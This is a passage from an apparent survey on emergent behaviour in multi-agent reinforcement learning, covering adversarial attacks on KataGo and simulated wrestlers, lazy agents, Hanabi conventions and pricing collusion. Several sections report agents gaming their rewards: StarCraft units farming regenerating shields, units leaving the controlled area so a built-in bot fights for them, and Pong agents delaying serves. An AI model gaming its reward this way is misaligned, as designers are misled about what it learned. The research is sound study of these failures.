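The runner failed because of the particular way the attacker lay on the floor, not because of unusual behaviour in general. Blockers that moved at random or stayed limp won less than 1% of games. Gleave and colleagues then "masked" the runner by replacing its view of the opponent's position with a fixed value. The masked runner did worse against normal blockers, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. But it won 99% of games against the attacker, which had been winning purely through what the runner observed.

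In Sumo, an agent that falls loses, so the attackers learned to kneel in the centre of the ring instead. One victim fell over trying to tackle the kneeling attacker in 88% of games, but against two other victims kneeling worked less well than normal wrestling. Attacks on ants were much less successful. Gleave and colleagues think this is because the attacker controls fewer of the numbers that an ant observes, 15 instead of 24. Ants are also harder to knock over, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

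The original reward may have helped create the runner's weakness. Bansal and colleagues gave a successful blocker 1,000 points if it was still standing at the end and 0 if it wasn't, while Gleave and colleagues counted every successful block as a win. The original reward therefore encouraged blockers to stay upright, and the runner would have had little practice against opponents that lay down.

Training the runner further against the attacker reduced the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But a runner retrained only against the attacker lost its ability to deal with normal blockers. A runner retrained against both did better, though normal blockers still won 57% of games against it, up from 48%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against both retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the first attacker had. They won by physically blocking the runner, lying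 where it would trip over them.

### The attacks on KataGo

The wrestlers may have been easy to fool because they were well below human level. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this explanation on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo learned by self-play. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations, and the number of search steps, called visits, can be adjusted.

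The attacker used a similar search, but predicted KataGo's replies by running a copy of KataGo's network. The attacker started with random parameters and trained against early versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones with more search.

The first successful attack relied on the scoring rules. KataGo was trained and configured to use rules that give a player no points for territory that still contains enemy stones, even doomed ones. The attacker left a few stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo passed as if the game were over, the attacker passed too, and the game ended with the attacker ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo.

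Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. They trained another attacker against the patched version, and it found a weakness in KataGo's actual play. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until very late in the game, often one move before the capture.

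| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 search visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The attack used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training, but the resulting agent plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it.

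The same agent won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs shouldn't win any games at that level. The agent was also at a disadvantage because its search still assumed that the opponent would reply like KataGo.

People transferred the attack much better. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the method from game records and used it without computer help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the method against several programs, including ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and FineArt.

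KataGo had been public for about three years by then, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Strong players and hobbyists used the program constantly, but they were trying to play well, which rarely leads to such positions.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its self-play training so that 0.08% of games started from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version that used only 32 visits. After more training, however, the attacker used a slightly different ring and won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

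Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences:

- They examined later KataGo networks, which had practised on more of these positions.
- They trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds, with 18% of KataGo's games in each round against the latest attacker.
- They built a new Go program with a different type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that such a network might misjudge large groups. The new program used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

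For each defence, they trained new attackers.

| Defended program | New attacker's win rate | Visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 42% | 65,536 |
| Program with a vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

All four attacks in the table used a ring. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack on the December 2023 network that didn't use one. It got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, in a position where a rule against repeating earlier board positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but was less effective against deeper search.

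The nine-round experiment resembles hide-and-seek in that each side keeps adapting to the other. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers but had not learned a general defense. The attacks differed in the size and location of the ring and in the stones inside it, which hardly matter to a human player. Even a novice can defend against all of them once someone explains the trick, but the network had to learn each version separately.

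Since the transformer was vulnerable too, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. A program that only plays an equally strong copy of itself gains little from exploring such positions and may learn a way of judging groups that fails on rings. They also leave open the possibility that the problem lies in deep learning more generally.

The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the results don't show whether current versions of KataGo are still vulnerable. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) uses the attack as an example of how fragile such agents can be. It describes MADRID, a method that looks for weaknesses by searching for difficult game situations, without first training an attacker.

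### What winning measures

The difference between the two kinds of experiment can be written down with φ(*v*, *w*), the result when agent *v* plays agent *w*. Competitive training increases the average

Σ *p*(*w*) φ(*v*, *w*),

where *p*(*w*) is the share of training games against opponent *w*. An adversarial test instead estimates the agent's exploitability, which in a symmetric game is the largest value of φ(*w*, *v*) over every possible opponent. An opponent that never appears in training has *p*(*w*) = 0 and no effect on the average, but it can determine the exploitability. Reward from beating current opponents therefore measures strength against those opponents only. In Go, this was enough to produce an agent that beats every human who plays normally and loses to a person with one good trick.

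These failures don't fit neatly under misspecification, loopholes or unwanted equilibria. KataGo was correctly rewarded for winning, and the ring attack doesn't break any rules or depend on a flaw in the simulator. KataGo's policy was not an equilibrium, because an opponent could gain a great deal by switching to the ring attack. Self-play had stopped finding improvements, which looks the same to an observer as having reached an equilibrium.

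The attacker can practise against a victim that isn't allowed to learn. This is a reasonable test because developers often deploy agents with fixed parameters. Gleave and colleagues point out that this is standard in safety-critical systems, where retraining after the checks could introduce new faults. Fixing the parameters of a perfect Go player also wouldn't make it exploitable. The test is less fair to systems that continue to learn while in use, and Tseng and colleagues suggest such learning as a possible defence.

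### Would more varied opponents help?

If self-play covers too few opponents, the obvious remedy is to add more. Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues both list population-based training methods, including AlphaStar's league, as promising alternatives. Theory also supports this approach in two-player zero-sum games, where an agent can repeatedly learn the best reply to an equal mixture of all its earlier policies. The mixture then approaches an equilibrium, provided the agent finds the best reply each time.

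Experiments partly support the idea. Pools helped humanoid wrestlers, and the exploiters in AlphaStar's league became less successful over time, as expected if the main agents had fewer weaknesses left. The nine rounds of training in Go also made attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of games against the final defender at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits, a setting at which the original attack had beaten the undefended KataGo almost every time.

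But more opponents don't necessarily provide more variety. All the attackers in the nine rounds used some form of ring, and training against them still didn't protect the defender from the next variation. Another obstacle is that training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender.

It is also hard to know when to stop looking for weaknesses. In three of the nine rounds, the attacker did poorly against the defender it was training to beat, and anyone who had stopped after one of those rounds could have concluded that the defence was working. The final attacker then beat all three defenders, even when they used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues conclude that these defenders had probably been no more robust than the last defender, and that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training.

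## Experiments with shared and partly shared rewards

Agents that share a single reward also develop unintended strategies, even though they have no reason to exploit one another's weaknesses as the attackers in wrestling and Go exploited their opponents'. In experiments, some team members have stayed idle, and teams have found ways to avoid the task and developed private codes that no outsider could follow. When agents' interests only partly agree, a small change to the reward or the environment can determine whether they share or fight.

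### Credit assignment and lazy agents

A shared reward measures how well all the agents did together. Suppose ten warehouse robots each receive the team's total deliveries per minute as their reward, and each robot's own deliveries vary randomly from minute to minute. If one robot tries a better way of lifting parcels, the effect on its reward is mixed with the random variation of all ten. The reward's variance is ten times as large as it would be if the robot were rewarded only for its own deliveries, so the robot needs about ten times as many trials to detect the same improvement.

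Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, call rewards spurious when they come from teammates' behaviour that the agent can't observe. For example, a robot that happens to be standing still when a teammate makes a delivery also gets the reward, and the next update makes standing still slightly more likely.

One alternative is to let a single learner control the whole team, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. With eight actions each, two agents have 64 joint actions and five have 32,768. Sunehag and colleagues found that even with two agents, this central learner could learn a policy in which one agent did the work and the other was "lazy".

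They explain this with a two-player soccer team whose reward is the number of goals it scores. Suppose the better player scores on 30% of its shots and the weaker one on 10%. Each time the weaker player shoots instead of passing, the team scores 0.2 fewer goals on average, so the weaker player learns not to shoot, gets no practice, and stays weak. The reward counts goals correctly, and passing is the better choice at the players' current level of skill. But the pair may not be at an equilibrium, because the weaker player might help the team by switching to a policy that shoots well, though it would have to miss many shots before it learned one.

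Sunehag and colleagues kept the shared reward but changed how the agents learn from it. In their method, value decomposition, each agent *i* has its own Q-value, an estimate *Q̃*ᵢ based on its own history of observations *h*ᵢ and its action *a*ᵢ. Only the sum of these estimates has to predict the team's return:

*Q*(*h*₁, …, *h*ₙ, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) ≈ Σ *Q̃*ᵢ(*h*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ).

When the prediction is wrong, the correction goes to every agent's network. But an agent can learn to predict a reward only if something in its own observations regularly precedes that reward. In the game Fetch, the team gets 3 points when either agent picks up an object and 5 when it drops the object off. The agent carrying the object can anticipate those 5 points, while its partner at the other end of the map usually can't. The two agents' estimates came to differ in this way during training, although the agents received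 no signal showing which of them had scored.

Sunehag and colleagues compared the methods on seven combinations of tasks and maps, with ten runs each. Value decomposition did much better than either a central learner or agents that learned separately from the team reward. But even with value decomposition, one agent became lazy in the version of Fetch with a single narrow corridor, unless the two agents shared their network parameters so that one agent's practice also trained the other. Agents that shared parameters and also received a label for their role learned this task perfectly.

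Sharing parameters made training harder in another game, Checkers, where a wall of lemons separates the agents from the apples. One agent earns the team 10 points per apple and loses 10 points per lemon, while the other earns or loses only 1. The team does best if the second agent eats the lemons in the way and leaves the apples to the first. A shared network was harder to train because the two agents need different policies and their rewards differ in size.

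A sum of separate estimates also can't represent some kinds of teamwork. On the risky path in Devlin and Kudenko's game, for example, each agent has two actions, and the agents get 10 if their actions match and −10 if they don't. If each agent has one number per action, the two matching combinations add up to the same total as the two mismatched ones, because both totals contain all four numbers. The actual rewards add up to 20 and −20, so no set of four numbers can fit them. Sunehag and colleagues list non-additive combinations as future work.

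### Two StarCraft teams that avoided the fight

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in which a separate learning agent controls each unit of an army. Dharna and colleagues collected two accounts of agents that raised their reward without learning to fight as intended.

In the first, the designers had added a reward for damaging the enemy, including its shields. Units of the Protoss, one of the game's races, slowly regain their shields. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's designers, says the agents learned to spare these units, wait for their shields to recover and then shoot the shields down again. Suppose an enemy has 100 health points and 50 shield points. Destroying it earns 150 points once, but each extra round of waiting and shooting adds 50.

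This reward was misspecified because it counted damage but not recovery. A potential-based bonus would have subtracted points as the shields recovered. The shared reward probably helped the exploit persist, since any unit that killed the enemy would have ended the supply of points for the whole team.

The second account comes from Jakob Foerster, who worked on the first experiments without extra rewards. The team's reward was rising, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to win battles. When they watched the games, they saw that the agents had left the area where the simulator let them control their units. The simulator then returned the units to StarCraft's built-in program, which fought quite well. The whole team had become a lazy agent, rewarded for the work of a program that wasn't learning.

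The researchers closed this loophole by changing the boundary so that the built-in program no longer took over. In Foerster's case, the reward rose even though the agents had learned almost nothing about combat, so a rising reward can mislead researchers.

### Private conventions in Hanabi

A team can also learn what its designers wanted and still fail when one member is replaced. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without talking. They score 1 point if they choose the same lever from the first nine, or 0.9 if they both choose the tenth. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time. But separately trained pairs can settle on different levers, so agents from different pairs match only about one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Players who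 have not trained together should both choose the tenth lever, because it is the only one they can tell apart from the rest.

Hu and colleagues then turned to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They must play cards in the right order, using a limited number of hints about colour or rank, for a maximum score of 25. Since a hint carries little information, good partners read extra meaning into it. For example, a pair might agree that a hint about blue means "discard your first card".

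The researchers trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the network designs and random starting points. They then compared how well each agent scored with its training partner and with the other 11 agents trained by the same method.

| Training method | Average score with training partner | Average score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
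| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods look almost equally good in the first column, so a designer who tested agents only with their training partners would have missed the problem. In one mismatched pair, an agent gave a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

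The same failure occurs without neural networks. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) ran a much older type of learning algorithm 30 times on a tiny version of Hanabi. Agents from runs that learned different conventions failed to coordinate when paired with each other.

Other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, uses the game's symmetries. Swapping all the blue cards with all the red ones leaves the rules of Hanabi unchanged, so any convention about a particular colour is arbitrary. Let Φ be the set of all such relabellings φ, and *J*(π₁, π₂) the expected return when policies π₁ and π₂ play together. Self-play looks for the policies with the highest *J*(π₁, π₂), while other-play maximises the average of

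*J*(π₁, φ(π₂))

over all φ in Φ. In practice, each player sees the colours under its own random renaming, which changes from game to game. A rule like "blue means discard" then stops working, because the partner may see blue as green. Rules about card ranks survive. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) notes that agents trained this way tend to hint at the rank of a playable card, and their partners often play it without knowing its colour.

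Some private conventions also remain under other-play. One agent trained this way used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Renaming the colours doesn't affect this rule, but an unfamiliar partner wouldn't understand it. Other-play also requires the designers to know the game's symmetries in advance.

Hu and colleagues tested two bots with 20 members of a board game club, who played one game with each. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with a strong self-play bot. In 20 comparisons between two people who played the same deck with different bots, the other-play bot scored higher in 15 and tied in two. The self-play bot had averaged 20.99 with separately trained partners that differed from it only in their random starting point. Scoring well with such partners is therefore weak evidence that an agent will score well with people.

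Each private convention in Hanabi is an equilibrium, and with the training partner it is nearly the best one available. It becomes a problem only if the designers want the agents to play with partners they didn't meet in training. KataGo had a similar gap in its training, but it took a deliberate attacker to exploit it, whereas in Hanabi an unfamiliar partner who is trying to cooperate is enough to cause failure.

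### Changing one number in Pong

To isolate the effect of the reward structure, researchers have to change it and nothing else. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues did this in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) using Pong, a video game in which two players use paddles to hit a ball back and forth. The player who misses the ball always gets −1, and the player who scored gets ρ, which the researchers set anywhere from +1 to −1.

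| ρ | Reward structure | What an agent gains from the other's miss |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Opposed, as in normal Pong | 1 point |
| 0 | Mixed-motive | Nothing |
| −1 | Shared | It loses 1 point, like the other player |

At ρ = +1, the agents learned to return the ball, win points and restart play quickly. At ρ = −1, they learned to keep the ball in play for a long time and to pass it straight across the screen without bouncing it off the walls. Sometimes both paddles moved to the top edge and sent the ball back and forth along it. This may have helped because at least 5% of each agent's moves during training were random, and a paddle at the edge can only drift in one direction. Tampuu and colleagues also trained agents at values of ρ in between and describe a progression from competitive to cooperative play.

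The cooperative agents also learned to wait longer and longer before serving again after they lost the ball. Every reward in this version was a penalty for a lost ball, so the agents could avoid penalties by keeping the ball out of play. Even if they eventually served, the delay made the next penalty count for less because the agents discount future rewards. The researchers wanted the agents to keep the ball in the game as long as possible, but under this reward, agents that never served would score as well as agents that kept a rally going forever. A small reward for each return would have expressed the goal better, although agents might then have looked for the easiest possible rally.

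The game, the learning algorithm and the penalty for missing were the same in every condition, so the difference in behaviour must come from ρ. Few studies of emergent strategies allow such a direct conclusion. But the result comes from one simple two-player game, where cooperating takes much the same skill as competing.

### Scarcity and conflict

The reward structure alone doesn't determine how agents treat each other. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes a game called Gathering, in which two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. Each apple grows back after a set time. An agent can also fire a beam, which earns no points but removes the other agent from the game for a while after two hits. The experiments varied the supply of apples and kept the rewards the same.

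The researchers varied the apples' regrowth time and the length of the time-out, trained the agents for 40 million steps and measured how often they fired. The agents became highly aggressive, firing more often, when apples were scarce or time-outs were long.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agent can pick at most one apple every five steps. If a new apple appears every two steps, both agents can pick as fast as they can, and aiming the beam only wastes time. If a new apple appears every ten steps, two agents that share equally get 2.5 apples each in 50 steps. An agent that removes the other player for those 50 steps can get 5. Using the beam then gains it 2.5 apples, minus any it misses while aiming, even though the reward function is the same in both cases.

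In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey. When one catches it, every wolf within a set distance of the prey receives a team reward. Leibo and colleagues varied the size of this reward and the distance. Increasing either one encouraged cooperation, with more wolves near the prey at each capture.

To check that these games really are social dilemmas, the researchers estimated a payoff table from trained policies. For Gathering, they took peaceful policies from agents that had learned in rich environments and aggressive ones from agents that had learned in poor environments, then matched them against each other. Let *R* be the return when both cooperate, *P* when both defect, *T* for a lone defector and *S* for a lone cooperator. A game counts as a social dilemma if

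- *R* > *P* and *R* > *S*, so mutual cooperation beats both mutual defection and exploitation by a defector;
- 2*R* > *T* + *S*, so mutual cooperation also beats taking turns at exploiting each other;
- *T* > *R* (greed) or *P* > *S* (fear), so there is some reason to defect.

Leibo and colleagues call a Markov game a sequential social dilemma if cooperative and defecting policies produce the payoffs of a social dilemma. Both Gathering and Wolfpack turned out to be prisoner's dilemmas, in which agents have reason to defect both to exploit a cooperator and to avoid being exploited.

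Although the two games' payoff tables have the same form, some changes that made agents more cooperative in one game made them less cooperative in the other. In a payoff table, cooperating and defecting are single choices, but agents in a Markov game first have to learn how to do either. In Gathering, aggression is harder to learn because agents have to aim, while peaceful agents can ignore each other. In Wolfpack, the harder skill is hunting together. A change that makes difficult skills easier to learn can therefore make agents less cooperative in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack.

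The aggression in scarce environments looks like an unwanted equilibrium, since both agents spend time shooting that they could have spent gathering. But how often an agent fires is only a rough measure of hostility, and even if the agents' learned behaviour stops changing, one of them might still have a better reply to the other's strategy.

### Paying agents to dislike inequality

If self-interested agents end up in conflict, designers can try changing what they are interested in. Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed an idea from behavioural economics, where researchers had proposed that many people dislike unequal outcomes even when they are the ones who benefit. In a group of *n* agents, agent *i* then learns from the adjusted reward

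*u*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (α/(*n* − 1)) Σ max(*e*ⱼ − *e*ᵢ, 0) − (β/(*n* − 1)) Σ max(*e*ᵢ − *e*ⱼ, 0),

where *r*ᵢ is its ordinary reward and both sums run over the other agents *j*. The quantities *e* are running totals of recent rewards in which older rewards gradually fade, since comparing rewards at a single moment would mean little when apples arrive one at a time. The coefficient α sets the penalty for having less than others, which one can think of as envy. The coefficient β sets the penalty for having more, which resembles guilt.

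Hughes and colleagues used two games in which selfish behaviour brings immediate reward but does damage later. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody keeps a river clean, and cleaning brings no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so agents that pick a patch bare destroy it for everybody. Agents in both games can also give up some of their own reward to punish others.

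Guilt increased cooperation in Cleanup, but envy did not. The formula suggests a reason. Suppose one of two agents cleans and earns nothing while the other has recently eaten ten apples. Guilt gives the eater a penalty of 10β, which it can reduce by doing some of the cleaning. Envy gives the cleaner a penalty of 10α, and the easiest way for the cleaner to reduce it is to stop cleaning and eat. In Harvest, by contrast, an agent that holds back falls behind one that takes everything, so envy gives it a reason to punish the greedy agent, which could make greed less rewarding.

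The method can fail in simpler games too. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) found that agents with inequity aversion did not learn to cooperate in a two-player prisoner's dilemma, with either the original payoffs or the same payoffs scaled up. They stress that the method's two coefficients need careful tuning.

Tuning can only do so much, as the payoffs from the earlier dilemma show (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 and 0 when only one defects). With the adjusted reward, a lone defector gets 5 − 5β and a lone cooperator gets −5α:

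- Against a cooperator, cooperating is better if 3 > 5 − 5β, which means β > 0.4.
- Against a defector, cooperating gives −5α and defecting gives 1, so defecting is better whatever the coefficients are.

Enough guilt makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection always remains one, because two defectors receive equal rewards and their guilt and envy terms are zero. Independent learners usually learn to defect first, and once both defect, neither gains by switching alone. Mixing the two players' rewards can remove this equilibrium, because a lone cooperator then gets a share of the defector's 5 points.

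Altmann and colleagues also object that the method penalises harmless differences. It penalises an agent that picks more apples through skill just as it penalises one that gains at its neighbours' expense.

### Learning the reward from the outcome

Several recent studies let the agents' results determine the reward instead of choosing coefficients by hand. In DRIVE, a method by Altmann and colleagues, agents exchange part of their rewards after each step. An agent that did at least as well as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own average reward and sends back the difference. With two agents, the first adds the difference to its reward and the second subtracts it from its own.

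In the dilemma above, suppose one player has been exploiting the other for some time. The defector reports 5, and the cooperator, whose average is 0, replies with −5. Their payoffs end up swapped, with 0 for the defector and 5 for the cooperator. Cooperating is now better against both a cooperator (3 instead of 0) and a defector (5 instead of 1). Multiplying all the payoffs by ten or adding a constant doesn't change this comparison, which is the advantage over fixed coefficients. A single defection after a long period of cooperation brings a milder response. The cooperator's average is still about 3, so it replies with −2, and the defector keeps 3, the same as it would have got by cooperating.

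Altmann and colleagues prove that their exchange favours cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas generally, but note that this doesn't guarantee that agents will learn to cooperate. In larger games with changing rewards, they report that DRIVE kept agents cooperating when earlier methods did not. The method also depends on truthful reports. In the first example, a defector that claimed to have received 1 point instead of 5 would keep 4, more than it could get by cooperating. A designer who controls all the agents can prevent false reports, but if the agents belong to rival owners, those owners might not want to.

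Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, go further and replace the game's reward during learning. Their method compares pairs of whole games on a group measure, such as total harvest, equality or peace. A neural network then learns to assign rewards to individual steps so that the better game gets the higher total. The agents train on these predicted rewards and never receive the group measure itself. If groups that leave isolated apples alone get larger harvests, the network can learn to reward agents for leaving them, even though nobody wrote that rule.

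The credit assignment problem takes a new form in one version of the method, where the network scores each agent's behaviour separately but the label depends on how the whole group did. A greedy agent in an otherwise restrained group therefore gets the same good label as its neighbours, and only many comparisons can distinguish its behaviour from theirs.

Caftory and colleagues report that their agents came closer to the chosen social goals than agents with standard rewards. They tested the method only in Harvest and present it as a proof of concept. Designers must also still choose the right measure. Sustainability, for example, is measured as the average time at which agents receive their rewards. In a game of 1,000 steps, a group that eats steadily scores about 500, while one that waits until the last 100 steps and then strips the field bare scores about 950. The researchers also combine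 several measures, which makes such tricks harder but doesn't rule them out.

*Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) ranks games by how well a group withstands a disruption and recovers from it. It compares disrupted and undisrupted games on four indicators: how much each agent has eaten, how many apples remain, how unequal consumption is and how long agents go without food. It combines the scores with a harmonic mean, which one low score pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. For example, scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.25 have an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.57.

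From these rankings, the researchers learn a reward *R*(*s*) for each state. In one version, the probability that game A ranks above game B is

exp(Σ*R*ₐ) / (exp(Σ*R*ₐ) + exp(Σ*R*ᵦ)),

where Σ*R*ₐ and Σ*R*ᵦ are the total learned rewards of the two games. If A's total is one point higher, the formula gives A a 73% chance of ranking above B. Learning adjusts *R* until these probabilities fit the observed rankings as well as possible.

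They then trained agents on individual rewards, on the learned reward or on a mixture of the two. They report that with the mixture, the group kept functioning under disruption and ran out of apples less often. The main environment was an 8 by 8 grid with two agents and a single tree of 16 apples, though some further experiments used larger grids. Two agents around one tree face an unusually simple version of the problem, because if the apples run out, only one other agent could have eaten them.

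### From small grids to larger groups

Researchers can isolate causes in these simulations. They can change the reward for a lost ball or the time an apple takes to grow back, repeat the training from new random starting points and record every action. In a real fishery, the price of fish, the number of boats and the rules might all change in the same year, and nobody could rerun that year with only one of them changed.

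The drawback of this control is that most of the conclusions come from very small worlds. Many of the experiments have two agents, a handful of possible actions and an exactly specified reward. The agents can't leave, bring in allies or agree on new rules unless the designers have provided an action for it. When scarcity leads to aggression in an experiment, the designers have already given the agents a beam to use against rivals and few other ways to deal with them.

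Size can also change the result. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach a common goal on square grids with sides of 8 to 32 cells. Across 19 combinations of grid size and crowding, with 50 runs each, the agents coordinated reliably only on small, uncrowded grids. Success fell towards zero as the grids became more crowded, and was lower on larger grids at the same level of crowding.

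Yamaguchi counts success only when every agent arrives, which may explain part of this drop. If each agent independently has a 99% chance of arriving, a group of 8 succeeds 92% of the time and a group of 128 only 28%. Training also stopped after 1,500 games, which may be too few for the larger groups. But the pattern seems to depend on more than size, because in another test, when Yamaguchi removed the label identifying each agent to itself, success no longer varied with crowding.

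Before relying on a result from two agents on a small grid, a designer would therefore have to repeat the experiment with more agents, more space and different observations. The reason scarcity makes it worthwhile to remove a rival doesn't depend on the size of the grid, so the direction of an effect may well survive such changes, but the level of scarcity at which agents start shooting almost certainly does depend on grid size.

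## Pricing algorithms in simulations and markets

Many sellers now use software to set prices, so pricing is one of the few areas where researchers can compare simulated learning agents with data from real markets. In the simulations, each program's reward is its own seller's profit, and nobody instructs the programs to coordinate on high prices. Economists call prices above the competitive level supracompetitive. When rivals sustain such prices without an agreement, economists call it tacit collusion, which would be an unwanted equilibrium for customers.

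### Two sellers in a simulated market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two sellers with similar but not identical products. In each period, both set a price at the same time, and customers then buy one of the products or nothing. Seller *i* sells the quantity

*q*ᵢ = exp((*a*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)/μ) / (Σ exp((*a*ⱼ − *p*ⱼ)/μ) + exp(*a*₀/μ)),

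where *p*ᵢ is its price, *a*ᵢ the quality of its product and *a*₀ the appeal of buying nothing. The smaller μ is, the more readily customers switch to a cheaper product. With a unit cost of *c*ᵢ, the seller's reward for the period is its profit, (*p*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ)*q*ᵢ.

In the main experiment, each unit costs 1, say one euro. In the competitive benchmark, each seller maximizes its current-period profit given the other's price, and both charge about €1.47 and earn 22.3 cents per potential customer. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about €1.92 and earn 33.7 cents per potential customer on each. But if both sellers charge €1.92, either can earn 41.2 cents for one period by cutting its price to €1.66, which reduces the other's profit to 20.1 cents.

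The sellers therefore face a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A seller who undercuts gains about 7 cents once. If both then charge the competitive price forever, that seller loses about 11 cents in every later period. Undercutting is therefore unprofitable when the discount factor γ is above roughly 0.4, and the programs used 0.95.

They learned by Q-learning, each with a table of Q-values for every possible price *p* in every state *s*. The state is the pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 states and 3,375 entries. After each period, the program updates only the entry it has just used:

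new *Q*(*s*, *p*) = (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *p*) + α (profit + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *p*′)).

Here *s*′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the prices *p*′ available in that state. With α = 0.15, the old estimate has a weight of 85% and the new information 15%.

A program normally charges the price with the highest estimate, but it sometimes picks one at random to gather information. The probability of a random price falls over time as exp(−β*t*). With β = 0.000004, it is 67% after 100,000 periods and less than 2% after a million. The programs start without the demand formula and can communicate only through their prices.

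Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain, an index that compares the average profit π with the competitive profit π_N and the monopoly profit π_M:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N).

The index runs from 0 under competition to 1 under a perfect cartel. If each seller earns 32 cents, it is (32 − 22.3)/(33.7 − 22.3) = 0.85. This is the share of the possible extra profit that the sellers earn, so the same index can correspond to a large or small amount of money. Here, 0.85 means that profits are about 43% above the competitive level. If a monopolist could earn only 5% more than competing sellers do, the same index would mean that profits are about 4% above that level.

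Over a grid of 10,000 combinations of α and β, the average profit gain ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. Calvano and colleagues then varied the market and the programs:

| Change | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| None (two identical sellers) | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| Random shifts in demand | 0.80, or 0.70 with larger shifts |
| A seller that enters and leaves at random | Below 0.60 |
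| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
| Short-sighted programs (γ = 0.35) | 0.16 |

The last value is almost competitive, because the 15 available prices did not include the exact competitive price and the next price up would already give about 0.12.

### The forced price cut

High prices alone don't show why neither program undercuts the other. The programs might not have learned that undercutting is profitable, or it might be unprofitable because of how the rival would react. To find out, Calvano and colleagues took trained pairs and forced one program to cut its price for a single period, then let both follow their learned strategies again.

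The other program cut its own price in the next period. In pairs that had settled at 1.78, it cut its price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and it lowered the discounted profit of the program that made it by 3–4% on average.

After a small forced price cut, both programs dropped their prices below that cut before raising them again. This is what punishment would look like, whereas prices simply drifting back to their resting point would not have fallen further. The punishments were also temporary. A pair that punished permanently would have got stuck at low prices during training, when random experiments kept producing price cuts.

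The pair had reached an equilibrium in about half of the sessions. Over all sessions, the programs' return was only about 0.2% below what a best reply would have earned.

### Punishment or poor learning

Calvano and colleagues therefore interpret the high prices as collusion, which for economists requires a scheme of reward and punishment. Others point out that Q-learning can produce high prices where punishment is impossible.

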